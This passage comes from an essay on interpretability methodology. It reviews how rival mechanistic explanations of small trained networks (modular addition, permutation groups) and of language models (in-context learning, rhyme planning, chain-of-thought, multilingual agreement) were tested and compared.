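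Such results carry over only partly to trained networks. Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures they found would occur there. A designed calculation also tends to have one route from input to output, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads and heads that work against the answer. Redwood Research gives the opposing heads as a case in which causal scrubbing could go wrong, because an explanation that leaves them out can recover too much of the performance and appear complete. A better trial network would be built with a backup part and an opposing part, and the researcher would check whether the method detects when an explanation omits them.

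## What happened when rival explanations of small trained networks were compared?

Different researchers studied nearly the same small networks and reached different conclusions about which algorithms the networks had learned. This happened for two mathematical problems, modular addition (adding numbers on a clock) and composing permutations (combining rearrangements of objects). Such networks should be among the easiest to explain, because researchers know the right answer to every input and can run the network on all of them.

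### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In these studies p is usually 59, and the networks receive two numbers, a and b, and output a logit for each possible answer.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed that small transformers do this by trigonometry. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call their proposal the clock algorithm. The network first places each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then adds the two angles, using the identities

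cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.50), which is the position of 1, at 30 degrees. The answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

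McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that ablation experiments had supported this account. But those experiments tested only the clock.

### The pizza alternative

The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with fixed attention, which can only average the points that represent a and b, and these networks still learned modular addition.

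They proposed that these networks use a different method, the pizza algorithm. The average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 on the clock, and their average lies on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. So the network only has to find the line nearest to the average, which divides the disc into thin slices like a pizza.

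It also has to treat opposite slices alike, which requires an absolute value. Neurons with the common ReLU rule, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can compute this easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The pizza algorithm gives the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, and the second is the clock's logit. The distance is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 6 and 7. It is zero for numbers opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. These two pairs have different sums, so this circle alone can't separate them.

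A network can reduce the problem by using several circles with different values of k. With k = 5, the distances for the first two pairs are reversed: 0.97 for (10, 3) and 0.26 for (6, 7). Adding the two circles gives the correct answer a logit of 1.22 for both pairs. In one of Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention networks, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs, and three circles did so for 91.4%.

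### Measurements that separate the two

Both algorithms give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't distinguish them by accuracy. They looked for other consequences of the algorithms by comparing two typical networks, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 on average | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
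| Distance irrelevance | Near 1 | Near 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle | The same for every a − b | Very low for some values of a − b | Zero for some values of a − b | The same for every a − b |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the point for a and to the same change in the point for b. The pizza algorithm averages the two points first, so the responses are identical. In the clock algorithm, the response to a change in a depends on b. The clock's formula implies that, on one circle, the similarity between the two responses for a given pair is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

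Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. In the pizza algorithm, this logit depends only on a − b, so the score should be low.

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Because the two formulas share a factor, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have been satisfied with 75% and missed the better explanation.

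There is therefore very good evidence that the fixed-attention network uses the pizza algorithm, but weaker evidence that the other network uses the clock algorithm. The second network's gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is far from the pizza's 1, but an exact clock should score about zero. Zhong and colleagues predicted only that the clock's gradients would be asymmetric, and that prediction can't show whether the network fell short of a full clock.

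### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one general algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each circle narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that circle, and several circles together leave only one number.

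McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks would use exact remainders whenever p is a product of smaller numbers. The networks did prefer circles that correspond to exact remainders, but they often learned only one such circle alongside others that didn't fit. The researchers therefore widened the hypothesis to approximate remainders. This was reasonable given the evidence, though the wider hypothesis rules out fewer possible results.

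McCracken and colleagues' account led to at least one falsifiable prediction, that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of p. This held for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of p. But this result doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong about the details. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that two programmers might write in different ways, and accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry it out.

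Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed clock networks also use pizzas. The two papers share most of their authors, so they aren't independent support for one another. The argument starts from a finding about the first layer of neurons after the attention step. Before the ReLU, each of these neurons computes approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b. If both waves have the same shift φ, then

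cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The brackets contain twice the coordinates of the pizza's average. The neurons that share this value of w receive no information about a and b beyond that one point inside the disc, however many neurons there are. An exact clock would instead give them the cosine and sine of the summed angle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one group of neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was the same disc as in a published pizza network. A simpler network that keeps a and b separate produced a four-dimensional shape, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

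The researchers then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions of these inputs were very similar for networks with fixed and learned attention, about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for the network that keeps a and b separate.

They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two scores, using every combination of inputs and outputs for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. Networks with fixed and learned attention overlapped on both scores, so neither can reliably identify a clock. The learned-attention networks' distance irrelevance depended partly on how their circles fitted together. In the example with k = 1 and k = 5, two pizzas together gave the same logit for two different values of a − b, so high distance irrelevance can be an artefact of adding several pizzas.

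This is good evidence that both kinds of network begin their calculation in much the same way. It is less certain that they use the same algorithm throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say the two are very close on all measures, but in their own table they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". They also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond to the sum a + b directly, and concluded that attention does a small part of the multiplying. They don't report repeating the one-circle test, whose result is harder to explain by adding pizzas because only one circle is left.

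A network that runs the pizza algorithm but has some clock-like neurons would fit most of these results, including the gradient symmetricity of 0.33. Mixtures should have been among the hypotheses from the start, since Zhong and colleagues had already reported networks that run several algorithms in parallel.

### Combining rearrangements

The second disagreement concerns groups, a more general kind of mathematical structure. A group is a collection of actions in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as some single action in the collection. One action changes nothing, and every action can be undone by an action in the collection. The turns of a clock hand by whole hours form a group. The rearrangements of objects in a row do too, but the order in which they are done matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps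 in the opposite order gives CAB. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so a network that combines two rearrangements has 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda explained such networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to every action, so that multiplying the matrices of two actions gives the matrix of the combined action. The clock algorithm does this with rotation matrices.

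*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024; not the Wu who led the Alpaca study) summarises Chughtai and colleagues' proposal, in which the network turns its inputs x and y into matrices and multiplies them. For each candidate answer z, it then calculates the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix for "do x and y, then undo z". In the simplest representation, the trace counts the objects that this sequence leaves where they were. The correct z leaves all five in place, so its trace is 5, while a wrong answer's is at most 3. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence was that the weights of each neuron were combinations of the entries of one such set of matrices.

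In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task with the same kind of network and proposed an algorithm based on cosets. A coset is a block of related actions. For instance, the 120 rearrangements of five objects can be split into five blocks of 24 by where each one sends the object in place 1. Stander and colleagues noticed that many neurons took nearly the same value for every rearrangement in a block.

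Suppose a neuron tests whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves that object to some place A, and the second moves an object from some place B to place 5. The object from place 1 reaches place 5 only if A and B are the same. The neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on A, and subtracts the corresponding number for B. A total of zero means the places match. Because a ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Tests like this for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify the whole combined rearrangement.

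Stander and colleagues backed their account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and so addition modulo 53 has no useful cosets.

| Intervention | Accuracy, combining rearrangements (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, adding modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
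|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The same interventions on a network that couldn't use cosets gave almost the same results. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but they provide little support for it because a network with another algorithm passes them too.

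### What both accounts had left out

Wu and colleagues examined individual neurons and found that Chughtai and colleagues' account and the coset account were both true of them, but that neither described well how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the ReLU steps, and the coset account was consistent with many possible weights, some of which would not work.

The missing structure was a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation. For example, if four objects are placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, every rearrangement of them corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The same is true of five objects in four dimensions, with five evenly spaced vectors.

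Each neuron's response depends on where the matrices send particular vectors in the set. This explains why its weights come from a representation and why it gives the same value throughout a coset, since all the actions in the coset send the vector to the same place. In the full algorithm, the network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, and all these neurons measure the vectors along one common direction.

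Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one four-dimensional representation of the five-object group much more often than another, although the matrices were the same size. This account also explained that difference. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations, the size of the smallest ρ-set predicted how often networks learned each one, but matrix size did not.

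### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. In this method, a program takes a network's parameters and an explanation of the network, and calculates a percentage of inputs that the network is certain to get right. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false.

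Running the network on all 14,400 inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A program that always returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy is quick, but the bound is vacuous because it holds for any network. A useful explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy with less work than trying every input.

The program has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
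2. Find how far the correct answer's logit is ahead of every wrong answer's in the idealised network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the idealised network puts the correct answer ahead by 3, and its differences from the real network could reduce this lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 4, the program can't count that input, although the real network may still answer correctly.

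Much of the saving comes from the second step. If the ρ-set account is true, the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so the lead is the same for every input. The program can then find the lead by running the idealised network once.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
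|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, excluding 45 networks with known departures from the account | 91.7% | Not given |

They describe no program for the representation account on its own. Since that account leaves the ReLU steps unexplained, it's hard to see what the idealised network would be. The coset account got 0% for every network. Its idealised networks ranked the right answer first, but their possible differences from the real networks were larger than that answer's lead.

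The guarantee for ρ-sets averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two kinds of departure from the ρ-set explanation in 45 networks. In some, the neurons didn't share a common direction. These networks also had larger weights and less confidence in the right answers, so training had probably settled on a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, perhaps because they approximate the full sum with fewer terms. Of the remaining 55 networks, about ten still had guarantees below 95%.

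The account did worse on the group of even rearrangements of five objects (those that take an even number of swaps), where it did not fit 78% of the networks. The method also failed to give meaningful guarantees about the networks' confidence, as opposed to their accuracy.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Wu and colleagues count a tight guarantee as strong support for an explanation. The program checks the explanation against the actual parameters and accounts for every difference between the idealised and real networks. A false explanation will usually produce an idealised network that differs too much from the real one for the guarantee to be tight. It is also unlikely to save time, because a shortcut works only if the network has the structure it relies on.

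A vacuous guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The program uses the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, and many small allowances can add up to more than the lead, so a true but incomplete explanation may get 0%. A researcher also has to translate the explanation into a program, and a different translation might have given a stronger guarantee. This is Duhem's problem again, because the failure counts against the explanation and its translation together.

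Interventions like those in Stander and colleagues' study have the opposite strengths. If an explanation implies that accuracy will collapse and it doesn't, that counts against the explanation, but a collapse may be consistent with several rivals. It makes sense to use both methods, though neither shows that an explanation is the only one that fits, since a second idealised network could also be close to the real one.

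Wu and colleagues also wrote both programs while favouring one of the accounts, which may have biased the comparison. They tried to help the coset account. It did not cover the constants that these networks add to each logit, which would have lowered its score, so they trained extra networks without them. The guarantee was still 0%. They also published the failures of their own account. A program written by someone who favoured the coset account would still test it better.

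This worry applies to most of the comparisons here, because the researchers who made them were also proposing their own accounts, and each comparison favored the new account. They had a reason to look for faults in earlier work, which helped, but nobody had yet had the same reason to look for faults in the new accounts.

The comparisons also didn't exclude one hypothesis and leave the other, which is the outcome Platt's method might lead one to expect. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset study refuted the claim that representations explain all such networks. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a different conclusion, at least for rearrangements of five objects. Someone choosing only between representations and cosets could have found evidence for either, but a third explanation accounted for both sets of evidence.

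## What happened when rival explanations of language models were compared?

Researchers can run a tiny network on every possible input, but they can test a language model only on the tasks they choose. When they compared rival explanations of language models, the result usually depended on that choice. For rhyming verse, they could rule out one rival in particular poems. For grammar, they could rule one out in one of the three constructions tested. For learning from examples, the best explanation changed with the measure used. For written reasoning, each of three rivals did best on some tasks.

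### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" will probably answer "late", even though nobody has told it to give opposites.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most in-context learning might come from induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Taken literally, this rule can only repeat text. They suggested that large models use a looser version that matches things that are similar but not identical.

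"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads appeared at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, and when the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper described its case as preliminary and indirect. It discussed alternative explanations, but not the one that later became the main rival, which nobody had yet described.

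That rival is the function vector, which two groups reported in 2023 and 2024. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can collect it from certain attention heads, called function-vector heads, while the model works through good examples. If they then add it to the activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model will often do the task anyway. In the example above, literal copying couldn't produce "late", because the word isn't in the prompt, but a head that passes on "give the opposite" could help.

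Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of its attention that a head gives to the right token when a random sequence repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts:

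function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it.

They then took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating the best induction heads therefore also removes some heads that are fairly good at carrying function vectors, and earlier studies had not accounted for this.

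Yin and Steinhardt controlled for the overlap by leaving the top function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy (how often the model is right after seeing ten examples) on 19 tasks. Without this control, ablating either kind of head lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads. With it, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Ablating the two kinds had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size.

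Backup heads can hide a component's importance, as they did in GPT-2 small. But if either kind of head were enough by itself, ablating the function-vector heads should also have been harmless, and it wasn't. A better objection is that Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads because they improve answers on tasks like these, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. This favours function-vector heads, even though they were tested on different tasks from the ones used to choose them. But this difference in selection doesn't explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

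The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from what each study measured. Olsson and colleagues didn't use few-shot accuracy as their main measure. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, since a model that learns from context should improve as it reads. Yin and Steinhardt tried both measures:

| Measure | Ablating induction heads, with the control | Ablating function-vector heads, with the control |
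|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same harm as random heads | Much more harm |
| Improvement from the 50th to the 500th token, models above 345 million parameters | Larger effect | Smaller effect, though the gap narrows with size |

The question "What causes in-context learning?" combined two questions, and each mechanism is the better answer to one of them. Olsson and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that "in-context learning" had both meanings, and explained why they chose the one they used.

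Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, so induction may matter early in training even if it contributes little to these tasks in a large trained model.

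Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why the induction scores of function-vector heads fall during training. Induction may be a stepping stone that heads replace with a better mechanism, or the heads may keep using induction but divide their attention between it and another mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads that have no notable induction score still harms performance a lot. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. This would show whether induction is necessary, but it might not distinguish the two explanations, since both could predict that it is.

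In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) changed how models were trained instead of altering trained models. If induction drives few-shot learning, extra training on induction should improve it. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with short snippets designed to train induction. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. For comparison, some models got snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

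Training on snippets didn't help consistently. On standard tests, the best snippet-trained model came within 0.3 points of the model trained on text alone at every size. On 19 simple tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, the results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but at a billion parameters the model trained on text alone did clearly better.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity without making it useful. Their measurements support this at the two smaller sizes, where the models trained with snippets formed strong induction heads in earlier layers. But at a billion parameters, the model trained on text alone formed its induction heads in earlier layers and had higher early peaks, so its better results aren't evidence against induction. The snippets also displaced some ordinary text, which alone could have lowered the scores.

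Sabry and Belz also ablated the strongest induction heads. In the largest text-only model, this lowered the score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the largest model trained on forward snippets, the figures were 14.5% and 2.6%. The study compared induction heads only with random heads, so the harm could have come from heads that also carry function vectors, which would be consistent with Yin and Steinhardt. The results are also noisy. In the smallest text-only model, ablating random heads raised the score by 17%.

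Together, these studies are good evidence against the claim that heads that only do induction are responsible for most few-shot learning in larger models. They don't rule out a role for induction in small models, in predicting long texts, or early in training.

### Planning a rhyme or improvising it

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then choosing one that rhymes. It could also choose the last word first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, expecting it to improvise.

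The main example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If Claude plans the rhyme, it should already represent "rabbit" when it begins the second line, and changing that representation should change the line, whereas improvising wouldn't require it to represent the word that early.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculations of a network's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used it to draw a diagram of the features that influenced Claude's output of the word "rabbit". Because the diagram describes the transcoder rather than Claude, they treated it as a source of hypotheses, which they then tested on Claude.

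Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers then made several interventions:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other position.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and looked at the words before the end of the line. The wording changed to one that suited "habit".
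- They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let Claude write the whole line. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the added word.

Adding "green" made a poem about moonlight continue "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes with "light". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature probably represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

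Adding a strong signal shows only that Claude *can* use a planned word. The suppression experiment is better evidence that it normally does, because it removes a signal that Claude produced itself. Together, the results rule out pure improvisation for the poems where the planning features were active. They are also a rare case of researchers publishing the refutation of their own first guess.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may improvise the rest, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published examples are a biased sample because they are successes, and that even in these the method captured only a small part of the mechanism. They rightly call the examples existence proofs, since an example can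 prove that a model sometimes plans but not how often it does.

Later studies needed more than two hypotheses. A model might store the coming rhyme without using it, or choose the rhyme early but make no preparation for it in the words before. These possibilities predict different results when a researcher examines the line break:

| Hypothesis | Is the rhyme readable at the line break? | Does changing it there change the last word? | Does it change the words before? |
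|---|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | No | No | No |
| Rhyme stored but not used | Yes | No | No |
| Rhyme chosen early, used only at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writing towards the rhyme | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching on three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. A study that used only probes would have reported planning in all three families.

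*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, which requires the same representation to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model might write "an" because it is about to write "accountant". Some models passed this test, and ablating the feature for the planned word changed their output. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

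*What's the Plan?* seems more favourable to planning, since it reports that steering (adding a direction to the activations) could change the rhyme across many models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ma and Rui's result. Steering can make a signal stronger than it would be in an ordinary run, so a model might respond to the signal without normally depending on it.

The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore doesn't settle how other language models write verse. For most of the models Ma and Rui tested, the evidence fits the "stored but not used" explanation better than planning.

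Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer mixture of mechanisms when they studied how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude might work out "Texas" and then "Austin", or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the intermediate step. But their diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and they concluded that the two routes coexist. This result fits Chamberlin's account of the Great Lakes, in which several causes acted together, better than Platt's tree, in which each experiment rules out alternatives.

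### Where written reasoning happens

Many language models do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. These steps may not show how the model actually found the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but inside the network one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, though, so the example doesn't show what happens when a model writes its steps first.

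Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (not the Wang who led the indirect-object study), sets out three hypotheses about why written steps help:

- **Hidden states:** the reasoning happens mainly in the activations, and the text is a partial report of it.
- **Visible text:** the reasoning happens mainly through the written steps, so their content matters.
- **Extra computation:** writing more tokens gives the model more calculation to work with, and it matters little what form this takes.

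The usual comparison is between a model that writes its steps and one that answers at once. The first has more text, different activations and more computation, so all three hypotheses predict that it will do better, and the comparison can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

According to Wang, a design that could separate them must meet three conditions. It must change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation separately. Every targeted change needs a matched control that uses the same amount of computation. And the researcher must say in advance which result would support which hypothesis. Wang turns these conditions into six versions of an experiment. For the sum of 36 and 59, they might look like this:

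| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Leave the model's run alone |
| Targeted change to the text | Change "carry 1" to "carry 0" |
| Matched control for the text | Make an equally long change that doesn't affect the sum |
| Targeted change to the hidden states | Patch in the activations from a sum without a carry |
| Matched control for the hidden states | Make an equally large change in an unrelated direction |
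| Extra computation only | Add meaningless filler tokens |

If changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" makes the model answer 85, and the matched control doesn't change the answer, that supports the visible-text explanation. If the model still answers 95 after that edit, but patching the hidden states produces 85, that supports the hidden-state explanation. If filler tokens improve accuracy as much as meaningful steps do, that supports the extra-computation explanation. Wang also recommends checking whether the answer can be read from the hidden states before it appears in the text.

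Most of the paper is argument. Wang defines the hypotheses, rereads published studies in light of them, and concludes that hidden states should be the default object of study. The published evidence is mixed. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of written reasoning when filler replaces the meaningful steps, which favours the extra-computation hypothesis. In other studies, researchers could tell from the hidden states whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing its reasoning, which favours the hidden-state hypothesis. Wang accepts that few of these studies match the amount of computation, so they can't decide between the hypotheses.

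The paper's own data come from three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wang compared three families of methods for improving a model's answers: steering its hidden states, having it write various kinds of steps, and running extra attempts or searches. To match the amount of computation, Wang used a weighted count of operations such as generated tokens, interventions and calls to a checking program. Before the test, Wang predicted which family should do best on each kind of task.

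| Task | Predicted winner | Actual winner | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | Hidden states | Hidden states | 1.9 points |
| Questions that require an explicit search plan | Visible text | Visible text | 2.3 points |
| Harder mathematics, with search and checking | Extra computation | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming | None | None | 0.6 points |

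The pattern was the same across four sets of artificial tasks, and wherever one hypothesis won, the same one won in all three models. Wang calls this a map of the conditions under which each hypothesis holds, and says that hidden states don't win in every case.

These results are less decisive than they look. The leads are small, and the table of main results gives no error bars. Some explanations also won because of how Wang set up the tasks. In the questions that require a search plan, the written plan determines what the model can retrieve, so the text is bound to matter. Comparing methods can show which one improves accuracy most for the resources it uses, but not how a model reasons when nobody intervenes.

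Wang's tests of the hidden states address this better. On the arithmetic problems, ablating the relevant hidden state lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than the strongest matched control did. Wang also compared corrupting the text while preserving the hidden state with ablating the hidden state while preserving the text. Accuracy with the hidden state preserved was 4.9 points higher than with the text preserved on arithmetic, but 1.9 points lower on the questions with a search plan.

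I doubt that the three hypotheses are full rivals in any case.

The hidden states carry out any extra computation, and they also produce the written text and read it back. Wang allows for this in describing the hidden-state hypothesis, under which extra computation helps by giving the hidden states more room to work. A result in which filler tokens help would therefore fit both the hidden-state and extra-computation hypotheses. It makes more sense to ask how much each factor contributes on a given task. Wang's data are limited and exclude none of the three hypotheses, but they suggest that the answer varies.

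### Grammar across languages

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are", and so do Italian and Bulgarian verbs. A multilingual model could learn this agreement separately for each language or use one mechanism for several languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, using four models and 15 languages, though not every language has every construction.

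They studied three constructions:

- **Number agreement:** "the man … is" and "the men … are".
- **Gender agreement of pronouns:** "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- **Filler-gap sentences:** in "I know what she saw", the word "what" fills the role of the object, so the sentence can end there. "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

For each construction, they used distributed alignment search, the method from the Alpaca study, to find, in one language, a single direction in the residual stream that switches the model from one ending to the other. Then they applied the same direction in the other languages. It worked there too, significantly better than in the control conditions. This also makes it less likely that the direction was an artifact of the search, because an artifact of searching in English would probably not work in Bulgarian.

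Boguraev and colleagues name a rival explanation. They had built the sentences in different languages from matching templates, so the direction might represent a translation between particular words, such as English "is" and Italian "è", with no general notion of singular and plural. They used three controls, but only one of them can distinguish this rival from shared grammar:

| Test | Shared grammar predicts | Word translation predicts |
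|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences in another language | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unrelated endings, such as "dog" and "give" | No transfer | No transfer |
| A different construction | No transfer | No transfer |
| New endings with the same grammar, such as "has" and "have" | Transfer | Little or no transfer |

The controls with unrelated endings and different constructions show that the direction is specific, but they would give the same result if the direction only translated words. The control with new endings distinguishes between the rival explanations, and its result differs across the three constructions.

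For number agreement, a direction trained on "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and "have", within and across languages. It worked significantly better there than in the other two controls. This is good evidence against the explanation based on word translation.

For filler-gap sentences, the new endings did significantly better than a different construction, but at most positions they did not do significantly better than unrelated endings. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to having fewer languages and to the way they scaled the scores. That may well be right, but it does not rule out the rival explanation. In their German and Dutch examples, only one of the two endings was new.

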